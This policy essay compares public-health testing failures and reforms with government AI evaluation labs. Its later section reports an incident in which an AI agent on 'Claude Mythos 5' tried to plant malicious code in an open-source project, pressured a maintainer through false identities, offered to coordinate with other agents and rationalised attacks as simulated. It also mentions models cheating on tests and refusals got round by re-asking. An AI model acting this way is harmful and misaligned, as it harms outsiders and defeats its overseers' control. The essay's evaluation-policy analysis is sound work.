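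By 28 September the CDC had reduced its list of unavailable tests to 19, with 16 paused and 3 discontinued. Rabies was no longer on the list, but both poxvirus tests were. The rabies and poxvirus laboratories had reportedly lost a similar share of their staff, so staff losses alone cannot explain why the rabies laboratory recovered faster.

Large state laboratories took on some of the work. New York's Wadsworth Center told CIDRAP News that its capacity to help was considerable, "but not infinite." Wisconsin's state laboratory expected no immediate effect on its own testing. According to a notice by Luedtke and Saito (2026), Oregon's laboratory might have to store some samples until the CDC could resume testing them. The delay may be acceptable for a research sample, but a doctor with a very sick patient needs the result soon.

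Private laboratories could replace only some of the missing tests. The CDC mentioned commercial alternatives for 9 of the 19 tests still unavailable in September, and for one of those, a poxvirus test, only "in some instances." Other laboratories may offer some of the remaining ten, which included tests for a rodent-borne virus and for the toxin that causes toxic shock. Few patients need these tests, so companies have little reason to offer them.

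### Whether strong centres hid weak local laboratories

According to Kirchhelle, a national centre can follow a disease across a country by analysing reports and a selection of samples, which costs much less than testing widely. As computers and genetic methods improved, officials hoped that a centre could do more with fewer local laboratories. This worked while outbreaks were small, because the centre could identify the microbe, send a team and stop the disease before many people needed tests.

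The arrangement looked safe because Britain and America had handled SARS well in 2003 and swine flu well in 2009. International reviews then scored countries on abilities such as detecting and reporting particular diseases, at which the American and British centres excelled. Many of the reviewers came from those two countries or had trained there. The reviews gave too little weight to whether ordinary laboratories could test far more people than usual if the centre failed to contain an outbreak.

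After SARS, the virologist Philip Mortimer warned that Britain had been lucky with the virus and had benefited from the laboratory network that the government was breaking up that same year. He argued that quick funding during a crisis could not build lasting capacity to respond. A British pandemic exercise in 2016 also exposed weaknesses. Ministers had heard the warnings, so the loss of local capacity was hidden mainly from people who judged the system by its national centre.

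In America, the CDC's own laboratories were also weaker than they looked. A BuzzFeed News investigation found that Congress, several administrations and the CDC's own leaders had neglected them for decades. In Scientific American's *CDC's Labs Are Making a Comeback. Now They Need Support*, Becker and two colleagues wrote that few CDC scientists had the qualifications to direct a diagnostic laboratory. They also criticised the agency's old belief that "only we can do it" and welcomed its later agreements with commercial laboratories. Their association represents state and local laboratories, which gain when the CDC shares its work, but the watchdog's audit supports their account of the shortages.

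The CDC's strengths in tracking disease and in influenza were thus a misleading guide to its ability to make a coronavirus test. A single score for the agency would not have shown that two or three people were responsible for that work.

### Other explanations, and the limits of three cases

Political decisions also mattered. Many journalists blamed the Johnson and Trump administrations, and ministers in London could have brought in NHS, university and private laboratories sooner. Such choices are hard to separate from the shortage of tests, because a government with few tests has to ration them, but the shortage didn't force ministers to wait before looking for help. Public Health England's position inside the health department may have made things worse by leaving its scientists less freedom to act or to disagree in public than their predecessors had.

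A shortage of local capacity explains England's difficulties better than America's. England had a working test but could not run enough tests. In the United States in February, local laboratories were waiting for a reliable kit, and other laboratories were waiting for permission to test. More staff in the state laboratories would have helped in March and April, when demand soared, but would not have made the faulty kit usable any sooner.

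Luck played a part in Germany's success. One of the world's leading coronavirus research groups happened to be in Berlin, and the country could call on many commercial laboratories. Either advantage could have helped even if Germany had cut its local health offices in the 1990s. Germany also differs from England and the United States in its hospitals, insurance and politics, and one success and two failures are too few to show how much each difference mattered. Kirchhelle chose the three countries after their results in 2020 were known, so the comparison could not test a prediction.

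Germany's experience shows that a government can strengthen its national centre without closing local laboratories to pay for it. England's 2003 reform shows that a laboratory can remain public and still become unavailable to the agency that needs it in an emergency.

Comparing the United States' responses to flu in 2009 and the coronavirus in 2020 removes some of the differences between countries. By 2009 its state laboratories had already been through three decades of cuts, yet the country had a working flu test in two weeks. In 2020 a working coronavirus test took seven weeks from the publication of the virus's genome. The flu team was dealing with a familiar virus and had recent practice, stored supplies and outside laboratories that could make their own tests. The coronavirus team had none of these advantages, which seem to have mattered more in the first weeks of an emergency than the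 total number of laboratories.

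## What happened when laboratory services were sold or outsourced

National comparisons cannot show how much harm comes from selling a laboratory or contracting out its work, because budgets, staffing and responsibilities usually change at the same time. Inquiries into individual failures are more useful because investigators can question witnesses, read the contracts and estimate what would have happened if officials had acted differently. But governments rarely hold an inquiry into a contract that worked, so these cases make outsourcing look riskier than it is.

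### Contaminated water in Walkerton, Ontario

In May 2000, bacteria, mainly a strain of *E. coli*, got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a Canadian farming town of 4,800 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002), by the judge who led the public inquiry, traced the contamination to manure from a farm near one of the town's wells.

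Seventeen government laboratories tested drinking water for Ontario's towns until 1996. Officials had planned to hand this work to private laboratories over two or three years, but a new provincial government that wanted to cut spending shortened this to two months. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *The Failure to Enact a Notification Regulation*, nobody assessed the risks. Officials knew of only six private laboratories in Ontario that were accredited for these tests, and relied on assurances that laboratories could quadruple their work.

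The government laboratories had followed a non-binding guideline to report unsafe water to the environment ministry, which would alert the local medical officer. After 1996 the ministry drafted a clause for towns' contracts with private laboratories, requiring the laboratories to report bad results directly to health officials. It sent the clause only to towns that had asked for its guidance, and the inquiry found no evidence that Walkerton received it.

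The town's first private laboratory followed the guideline anyway. Its president, Garry Palmateer, had been a government microbiologist for 22 years and started the company when his regional laboratory closed. In April 2000 the company stopped routine water testing because of pressure to cut costs. Its replacement, A&L Canada Laboratories, did mostly agricultural work. It had no microbiologist and no accreditation for *E. coli* tests, and it had never tested drinking water for another town's utility.

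A&L nevertheless correctly found that samples taken on 15 May were heavily contaminated. On 17 May it told Stan Koebel, the manager of the town's water utility, but nobody else. When health officials asked Koebel on 19 May whether there was a problem with the water, he said he thought it was "okay". On 21 May the officials told residents to boil their water, but they did not learn of A&L's results until 23 May.

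A&L's laboratory manager testified that he had not known about the guideline and would have told only his client even if he had. Some laboratories that did know about it also told only their clients, because a guideline could not override client confidentiality. Accreditation would not have helped, since the standard accreditors used required laboratories to protect clients' confidential information. Ontario had solved this problem for laboratories that test patients. These laboratories needed a licence, and the law required them to report certain infections to the medical officer within 24 hours.

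The inquiry concluded that a similar law for water would have led health officials to issue their warning by 19 May. That would probably have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses, or 13% to 17% of the total, but very probably none of the deaths. A warning on 18 May might have prevented 400 to 500 illnesses and possibly one death.

The lack of this legal duty therefore made the outbreak larger but did not cause it. O'Connor found that automatic monitors at the well would have prevented the outbreak. The utility's staff had also made up chlorine readings for years, and the environment ministry's inspectors had not caught them. The old reporting system had been unreliable too. In 1995, when government laboratories still did most of the testing, the health ministry asked 42 local health units whether they heard about unsafe water. Of the 21 that replied, only six said the environment ministry told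 them directly, as the guideline required.

Ontario made reporting compulsory in August 2000. The Government of Ontario's *Safe Drinking Water Act, 2002* also regulated testing and required laboratories to be licensed.

### America's only anthrax vaccine

In September 1998, Michigan sold its vaccine laboratory in Lansing to a new private company, BioPort, for about $25 million. It was the only US laboratory licensed to make anthrax vaccine. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate all 2.4 million military personnel, who needed six shots each, so the buyers expected an easy profit.

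Instead, they struggled to produce any vaccine that the FDA would let them ship. Salon's *The anthrax vaccine scandal* (2001) reported that shipments were still suspended when anthrax attacks began in the United States that autumn. The Pentagon had already cut its vaccination programme drastically. Hoffman's *Anthrax vaccine lab on verge of winning Pentagon approval* reported that BioPort had not shipped any doses to the Pentagon four years after the sale.

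These problems began before the sale. The FDA inspected the plant in November 1996, when the state still owned it. The following March, the FDA gave notice that it intended to revoke the licence, according to the Department of Defense. The plant closed for renovation in early 1998, months before BioPort bought it. The Pentagon had also depended on this one plant since the 1970s. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, defended the sale, arguing that the state laboratory had lost money every year and needed a large investment.

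But the sale did not solve the problems either, and the government kept paying. The congressional audit office GAO's *Contract Management* (1999) noted that the Pentagon had invested heavily in renovating the plant because it feared losing its only source of vaccine. The Pentagon then renegotiated its contract to give BioPort more financial help, which led to an audit by the DoD Inspector General, *Contracting of Anthrax Vaccine* (2000). According to California Healthline's *ANTHRAX*, the auditors reported "substantial doubt" that the company could deliver without still more money and said it had wasted millions on office renovations, travel and consultants. BioPort disputed claims that it was losing money.

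A stricter contract would not have given the Pentagon much more power over BioPort, which had predicted an $18 million shortfall for the year. If the Pentagon had fined it $10 million for late delivery, the company might have gone bankrupt, or the Pentagon might have had to return the money as aid. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Chairman Christopher Shays called the Pentagon "captive to the demands of the sole-source provider". He pointed out that Congress had insisted on two engine manufacturers for a new fighter jet, but that there was no second source of anthrax vaccine.

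Michigan, the seller, also had different interests from its customer, the Pentagon. Michigan wanted to stop losing money on an old plant. The Pentagon needed a guaranteed supply, but it did not own the plant and could not set the terms of the sale. It would have been safer with a large stockpile, a second licensed manufacturer or an option to take over the plant if deliveries stopped.

The company eventually became a working supplier. The Washington Examiner's *Costly program with a shady past* reports that the company built a $95 million plant in Maryland and won a $122.7 million federal contract for five million doses. The Mackinac Center was therefore right that the laboratory needed investment. But the United States had no new supply for several years, including during the 2001 anthrax attacks.

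### Vaccine makers in Canada and Australia

The University of Toronto founded Canada's Connaught Laboratories in 1914, and they made vaccines and insulin as a public service. In 1972 the university sold them to an investment company that the federal government had created. The government later sold its stake in that company, and a French vaccine maker bought Connaught in 1989. When COVID-19 vaccines became available in late 2020, Canada could not make them and had to import its doses.

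Many Canadians blamed the sale, but the connection is uncertain. The Toronto site never closed, and its present owner, Sanofi, still makes other vaccines there. Sanofi was late with a COVID-19 vaccine despite its money and experience, so a publicly owned Connaught might have been late too. But Canada had clearly lost control of Connaught. A public owner could have kept a factory ready to make another company's vaccine, even if this was unprofitable in normal years.

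Australia did have such a factory, although it had also privatised its national vaccine maker. The government founded the Commonwealth Serum Laboratories, now CSL, in 1916 and sold it on the stock exchange in 1994, under a law that limited foreign control. CSL grew into a large international business but continued to make vaccines in Melbourne. In early March 2021, Italy blocked the export to Australia of about 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Later that month, CSL released its first doses of the same vaccine, which it made under a government contract.

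Among these cases, CSL is the best example of a successful sale. The Australian government kept paying the company for products with few other buyers, such as antivenoms for Australian snakes, and so retained some influence over what CSL could make. But the government also depended heavily on one company. In 2010, CSL's flu vaccine caused convulsions in an unusually large number of young children, and officials stopped its use in children under five.

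### Reversals in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

Some American states outsourced laboratory services and later reversed the decision. New Jersey did so because commercialising its testing for tuberculosis and sexually transmitted diseases threatened core public health services, and Pennsylvania did so because its supplier was unstable.

A larger argument about privatisation in Pennsylvania began in February 1996, when Governor Tom Ridge proposed to contract out the state's public health laboratory and all 60 of its health centres, which tested and treated people for infectious diseases. The governor's office expected to save $1 million in the first year and more than $8 million a year after that, but it had not studied whether the plan would work. The state's House of Representatives voted 198 to 0 to stop the plan. The final law protected the laboratory and let the state privatise three health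 centres for a one-year trial.

Lopez, Rhodes and Herzenberg found in *The Quiet Dismantling of Public Health* (1998) that visits for sexually transmitted diseases fell by 40% to 50% in two of the three counties. In one of them, Dauphin, reported syphilis cases fell from 35 in the year before privatisation to zero in the year after. It is more likely that fewer people came for tests, or that the contractor did not pass on all the results, than that the disease vanished so quickly. A health department that judged its contractor by the number of reported cases could therefore have mistaken a decline in testing or reporting for success.

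Contractors also tested people for tuberculosis and then handed them over to state staff for further care, but some never received treatment. Nobody could tell whether the trial saved money, because the state had not measured what it spent supervising and helping the contractors.

Lopez and colleagues opposed privatisation and relied partly on interviews with 29 public health workers, some of whom may have feared for their jobs. Their sample was also small, covering three counties over one year. Their complaint about costs is harder to dismiss, because the state had justified the plan by its savings and then failed to collect the cost figures.

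### False negatives from a laboratory in Wolverhampton

In September 2021, people in south-west England began to report that they had tested positive for COVID-19 on rapid home tests but negative on PCR tests, which are done in a laboratory and are more accurate. Many of the PCR samples had gone to a laboratory in Wolverhampton run by Immensa, a private company. NHS Test and Trace, the government's testing programme, had hired Immensa to provide extra capacity when demand surged.

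Immensa's staff had set the wrong threshold for a positive result. Of the 417,000 tests the laboratory did between 2 September and 12 October, it reported about 9,000 as positive. Officials would have expected about 52,000, according to the *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation* by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over the programme that October. The difference suggested about 43,000 false negatives, which the agency later revised to 39,000. ITV News' *Investigators estimate 20 deaths and 55,000 infections linked to blunder in Wolverhampton* (2022) gives the likely consequences in its title. These estimates come from a model, so the true numbers could be quite different.

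Immensa had two contracts, from September 2020 and July 2021. Both required accreditation from the national accreditation body, but officials did not enforce the requirement. They had agreed early in the pandemic that accrediting laboratories for a new test would take too long, so they accepted a promise to seek accreditation and had no process for checking whether companies kept it.

Officials used their own 34-item checklist instead. They completed it from documents, without visiting the site. Some of the documents were in Italian because Immensa's parent company had its laboratory in Italy. Officials never finished the checklist for Wolverhampton during the 2020 contract, although the laboratory tested samples for months. In August 2021 they approved all 34 items, even though the accreditation listed on the form was for medical devices, not laboratory testing.

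The 2021 contract originally had five groups of performance measures. About three weeks after signing it, the parties kept only two, covering the laboratory's speed and testing capacity. Officials still received the share of positive results every day. At Wolverhampton it was below 1% on most days, compared with the 12.5% implied by officials' later estimate. Officials did not monitor this figure closely because it depends on who takes the tests. They could have allowed for that by comparing Wolverhampton with laboratories that tested similar groups of people.

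Officials could also have sent the laboratory samples they already knew were positive, mixed in with the others. Wolverhampton reported only about 17% of the expected positives (9,000 ÷ 52,000). If it had the same chance of detecting each known positive, it would have detected two out of two only about 3% of the time (0.17² ≈ 0.03), so two such samples would have had about a 97% chance of exposing the problem. In practice, officials would have needed more, including some with little virus, because a laboratory with a badly set threshold might still detect the strongest samples.

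People outside the central team had noticed problems. Public Health Wales questioned the laboratory's results in February 2021 because too many seemed to be positive. Test and Trace replied that it had found no issues, and the investigators found no reply to a more detailed letter in April. On 22 and 30 September, local staff in England suggested that Wolverhampton might be the cause of the false negatives. But the central team assumed the home tests were wrong and did not suspend the laboratory until 12 October. If the errors were spread evenly over the period, stopping on 22 September would have avoided about half of them.

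The investigators could not show that any single gap in contracting or monitoring had allowed the error, but they listed several missed opportunities to make it less likely or to find it sooner. Their terms of reference did not cover Immensa's conduct. Most of the panel worked for the agency that had taken over the contract, although none had been involved in the events. Those members had some reason to be lenient towards their employer, but the panel still criticised the agency in detail.

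The wider programme was more successful. Its network of public and private laboratories carried out almost 150 million PCR tests and, at its peak, could process more than 580,000 a day. The investigators knew of no other incident this serious in the programme's community testing, though smaller errors may have gone unnoticed because officials paid little attention to the share of positive results. Still, the government could not have built a network this large so quickly using only its own laboratories.

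### What a better contract could have prevented

The failures had four main causes, and contracts could deal with some of them much better than others.

| Cause | Main example | What a better contract could have done |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Walkerton | Required the laboratory to tell health officials directly, though a law would have been more reliable |
| Weak quality control | Immensa | Required accreditation, known samples and site visits, if officials enforced these terms |
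| Dependence on one supplier | BioPort | Very little without a stockpile, a second manufacturer or a right to take over the plant |
| Lost expertise | Ontario's water testing | Paid for qualified staff at the laboratory, but not replaced the government's own experts |

A reporting duty is the easiest of these to write into a contract. The clause that Ontario's environment ministry drafted would have been enough if Walkerton had used it and A&L had complied. But a contract binds only the people who sign it. Koebel, the laboratory's client, hid the results from health officials for days, so it would have been unwise to let his utility decide whether the laboratory should report them. A law that requires laboratories to report protects residents even when the client wants to keep a result secret.

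The contracts for Wolverhampton already required accreditation, so better wording would not have done much for quality. The 2021 contract also required Immensa to report problems, and the investigators found no record that it reported any. The government needed people who would notice when the company broke these terms. It employed experts on accreditation, but they had no part in drafting the contracts or choosing the companies. A quarterly review meeting was due in November, about two months after testing began, which was too late to catch an error during a surge in testing.

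Ontario shows how a government can lose the staff it needs to oversee private laboratories. In 1994 the head of the environment ministry's laboratories suggested that private companies take over routine tests, but warned that the ministry would need more staff to "support, regulate, monitor and accredit" them. The province let companies take over the tests but ignored the warning. That same year, the ministry began requiring accreditation from the laboratories it hired, because it did not trust all of their data, but it did not tell towns to do the same. A large ministry could be an informed buyer, but a small town's water utility probably did not know which questions to ask.

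Outsourcing also saves less once the government pays for supervision. Suppose a government laboratory costs $5 million a year and a company offers to do the same work for $4 million. The government appears to save $1 million, but if it needs five specialists at $150,000 each to check the work, the saving falls to $250,000. It could easily save the full $1 million by not hiring them, and people might not notice the missing checks until something went wrong.

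Buying from several suppliers reduces the harm that one of them can do. Test and Trace could suspend the Wolverhampton laboratory immediately because other laboratories could take its samples, while the Pentagon had to rescue BioPort because it had no other supplier. But spare suppliers cost money even in years when they aren't needed, and a government that always picks the cheapest bid may drive the others out of the market. Walkerton lost a laboratory with an experienced microbiologist this way.

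An emergency makes this harder because officials may have to choose between an unproven laboratory and no extra tests, so it is best to check suppliers before they are needed. England put Immensa on a list of approved laboratories in February 2021, almost seven months before the faulty testing began. Officials had time to visit the site and send it samples with known results, and they could have insisted on accreditation before giving it more work.

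## How far AI testing resembles disease testing

Lessons from testing water samples and swabs apply to AI only where testing a model resembles testing for a disease. The resemblance is closest for rare, grave dangers. Few doctors ever see a case of anthrax, so hospital laboratories seldom have the skills or protective equipment to identify it. *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Thomas Frieden's 2014 testimony to Congress, gives this as the reason the agency's laboratories were uniquely able to identify such microbes quickly.

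Tests of whether AI can help with biological and chemical weapons also have few paying customers. The shortage is smaller for hacking tests, because banks and software companies lose money to hackers and so have reason to pay. The comparison with disease testing therefore supports public funding for tests of the rarest dangers, and a public laboratory where those tests are also secret.

Experienced staff are as hard to hire quickly for AI testing as for disease testing. When the first chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute arrived in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher, according to AISI (2024). By the following May, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. That hiring was quick for a government but too slow for an emergency, so this similarity supports keeping a permanent team, though only a small one.

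### Checking a test against a known answer

Disease laboratories need reference methods, agreed ways of testing that other laboratories can check their results against. These work because somebody can supply a sample known to contain the microbe. AI testers have no equivalent, because nobody knows beforehand what a new frontier model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a model's success on a test as a lower bound on its abilities, and a failure may only mean that the testers did not draw out its full ability.

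Two competent laboratories can also get different results from the same model. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured ability and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI tests easy to game.

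Governments have begun to agree on testing methods. The international network of testing bodies, whose ten members include Kenya and the European Union, completed its first guidance on best practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That month, AISI and the American centre also published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If the two bodies also tested such a model separately, any differences in their results would help them find flaws in their methods.

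AI therefore needs a reference laboratory at least as much as disease testing does. But an AI laboratory's results deserve less trust than those of a good PCR test, and the laboratory does not have to belong to the government, since some of Germany's reference laboratories did not.

### Getting a sample and doing enough tests

A health laboratory can take a sample from a patient or a river and grow more of the microbe it finds. After China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, scientists anywhere could start designing a test. Testing a closed AI model, however, requires the developer's permission, which no published document can replace.

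This need for permission weakens the case for a public laboratory more than any other difference does. Private evaluators need the same permission, so a law on access could help both.

An epidemic also requires a separate test for every patient, whereas copies of an AI model are identical, so testers can learn about all of them by studying one. They need to investigate a few cases closely, and software can do much of the sorting. When Anthropic searched its old test records for cases where models had reached the internet, a first scan flagged 9.2 million records, and Claude reviewed them.

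Kirchhelle's finding that Britain and America suffered for letting their local laboratories shrink is therefore a poor guide to AI. A country probably needs one or two strong AI laboratories rather than a hundred. It might need far more people if an attack forced thousands of organisations to check their computers, but security companies already do that kind of work.

A disease test can last for years with small changes, whereas an AI test may become too easy within months. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, only one earlier model had completed one of its multi-step hacking simulations. By 1 December, two models had solved AISI's hardest simulation, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI acknowledges in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee frontier models.

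A government can stockpile testing chemicals for an epidemic, but a stockpile of AI tests would soon be worthless. This favours employing researchers permanently over buying a set of tests once. It also makes a public laboratory more expensive and more likely to fall behind.

AI testing differs from disease testing because a frontier model's developer usually knows it best, whereas a virus has no developer with a better laboratory than the CDC's. The developer's advantage weakens the case for a government doing all the testing itself, though it matters less for tests that need classified knowledge.

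### Accidents at Pirbright and the CDC

Public laboratories can cause the harm they exist to prevent. Britain's last fatal case of smallpox, in 1978, followed the virus's escape from a laboratory in Birmingham, according to the *Sixth Report* of the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle on two farms near Pirbright in Surrey. Pirbright had the only two facilities in the country permitted to handle the live virus: a publicly funded research institute and a vaccine factory owned by Merial. Both were using the same laboratory strain, which probably no longer circulated in nature. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) could not establish which facility had released it. The virus from the farms differed from Merial's at five positions in its genetic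 code and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to identify the source.

The virus most likely escaped through the drains. Merial had been growing it in batches of 6,000 litres, and its disinfection probably left some virus alive in the waste. The waste flowed into old, leaking pipes that both sites used. Contractors' vehicles may have carried contaminated soil to the first farm. The institute, Merial and the environment department had discussed replacing the pipes for several years, but nobody had provided the money. The department licensed and inspected the site and also paid for about 65% of the institute's work. Spratt saw a possible conflict of interest in this and recommended a separate inspector.

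The CDC's accident in June 2014 began when scientists tried to find a faster test for anthrax. They treated live bacteria with acid, saw no growth on a test plate after 24 hours, and moved samples to laboratories with weaker protection. Eight days after the experiment began, one of them noticed bacteria growing on the plate. The agency offered antibiotics to 81 staff. Nobody fell ill. The samples had probably been dead, because they had spent 24 hours in acid, while the bacteria on the plate had spent only ten minutes in it.

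The team had no approved written plan, and it used a dangerous strain when a safer one would have worked. The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. Frieden admitted that the CDC had corrected individual mistakes without dealing with the broader pattern.

### The 2026 incident at AISI

AISI's accident happened during a hacking test. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. The agent had created several false identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it conceded that in several cases harm was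 narrowly avoided and only because people were vigilant.

The testers ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations, and agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These agents also left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents used the accounts and files they found there.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and they had not broken out of a sealed environment. It had also turned off the developers' filters. Some of the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The behaviour began three days before the alert, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

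Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). At that rate, a closely watched trial of ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.79^10 ≈ 0.9). The runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the real chance may have been lower.

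AISI had warnings, as Pirbright and the CDC did. In April it had reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. It published its findings on cheating a week before the alert. The institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

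Unlike a pathogen, however, a capable agent can look for a way out. AISI's researchers later recreated the test in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to respect the limits of a test, even if its answers show that it can identify them.

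Private testers can make the same errors as public laboratories. Pirbright's virus may have come from the private factory, and Anthropic's four other incidents happened in tests built by an outside evaluation partner, which had connected Claude to the internet by mistake. But a government laboratory that asks for the most capable models with their safeguards off takes on more risk than one that tests ordinary versions. Its accidents can also leave a country without a tester. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

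### Crash tests, licensed laboratories and resident examiners

In car crash tests and AI tests, unlike disease tests, the tester examines a manufactured product, and one example represents all the others. American officials also use crash test results to set national standards, according to ABC News. But anyone can buy a car to test, and enough cars crash on real roads to show whether the tests predict injuries. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Crash testing is therefore a better guide to how a government should use its test results than to how it should get them.

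The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories instead of testing what they hold. It covers anyone who keeps listed pathogens or toxins. According to *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a laboratory needs a licence, FBI background checks, and plans for security, safety and accidents. Government inspectors examine it before it gets the licence and at each three-year renewal, and they sometimes arrive unannounced. By 2016, when roughly 300 organisations held licences, the programme had suspended or revoked about ten.

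This is a better model for containment, and it could cover developers as well as testers. It applies to research, so it would cover a dangerous AI model before release. So far, AI testers mostly have voluntary guidance, such as the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*.

The programme has two weaknesses that would matter more for AI. Its checklists cover pathogens already known to be dangerous but not new ones that someone might engineer, while most worries about AI concern new abilities. Canada deals with this by also requiring laboratories to assess the risks of unlisted pathogens. The inspectors struggle to keep up with the latest research, and Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect AI experts to be harder for governments to hire.

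The judgement that the programme has reduced risk relies partly on interviews with three former CDC officials. The suspended licences show that inspectors found serious faults, but not how many accidents the inspections prevented. The CDC's anthrax laboratory was subject to the programme at the time of its 2014 accident. Inspection can't replace testing, because a well-run AI laboratory may still not know what its model can do.

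An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), combines several of these approaches. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and set safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, an arrangement borrowed from the oversight of big banks and nuclear plants. This would give them better access to the AI models than a distant laboratory would have.

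### Lessons that survive the differences

Regular practice is as valuable in AI testing as in disease testing. The CDC's influenza team did well in 2009 because it made flu tests every year. AISI's staff could stop their own test within an hour partly because they knew how it worked. A laboratory that opened only in emergencies would lack both the regular practice and the familiarity with its own tests.

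Walkerton's lesson about reporting also applies to AI testing. The law should require testers to report dangerous results directly to officials who can act on them.

Governments can also adapt the practice of sending laboratories samples with known results. Officials could give a contractor a model trained to hide a particular ability and see whether the contractor found it without being told what it was. AISI has already used a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. A contractor that found the hidden ability might still miss one in a real model, but failure would give officials good reason to doubt the contractor's other results.

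The accidents suggest that a testing laboratory should have an outside inspector that is not also its main customer. AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and added monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It will have to keep improving both as models become more capable. A government that opens such a laboratory should fund containment before funding more tests, and arrange for another laboratory to take over urgent work if the first has to stop.

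## Whether a government laboratory can keep up with developers, and what it costs

Even a well-contained laboratory is of little use if its tests are always out of date. Sceptics expect this of a government laboratory because developers pay more, own more computers and see every new model first. AISI is the best test case because it has measured the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023 and publishes much of what it finds. It has kept up well enough to test important models before their release, but models now solve some of its tests almost as soon as it builds them.

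### How fast hacking ability is growing

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) brings together two years of results on hacking, biology, chemistry and software engineering. In Beaumont's summary, they show rapid progress in all four subjects and better safeguards.

AISI has published especially detailed results on hacking. To compare models over time, it uses 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a weakness in a program. The easiest 18 suit someone with technical training who knows little about security, while the hardest 8 normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

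To measure the rate of progress, AISI compares models with human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes its main measure, the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. A model that succeeds at four out of five tasks that would take an expert an hour has a "time horizon" of one hour. If the horizon doubles every d months, its growth over a year is

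annual growth = 2^(12/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon's doubling time, d, was 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were the start of a new, faster trend.

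These figures depend on how many tokens AISI lets a model use per task. The February estimate allowed 2.5 million, while a typical successful run in AISI's hardest test that autumn used 73 million. The short tasks have also become too easy. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported in May that the newest models scored too well on AISI's tests for the tests to measure their ability.

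### How far behind open-weight models are

A developer can refuse to serve a suspicious customer, but it can't cut off people who have already downloaded a model. Governments therefore want to know how soon open-weight models will match the best closed ones. To measure the lag, AISI gives both kinds of model the same tasks, finds the earlier closed model that scored about the same as the open-weight one, and compares their release dates.

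AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined two Chinese models in mid-2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

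AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking skills. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results cover only hacking, and the lag in biology or chemistry could be quite different.

The lag also does not predict how long it will take to catch up with newer models. By June 2026 GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved the frontier a long way in April, and catching up with them could take more than seven months. The joint test with the American centre in July found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

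Open-weight models were much cheaper than closed ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it matched, on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek sometimes refused, but the testers got round this by asking again.

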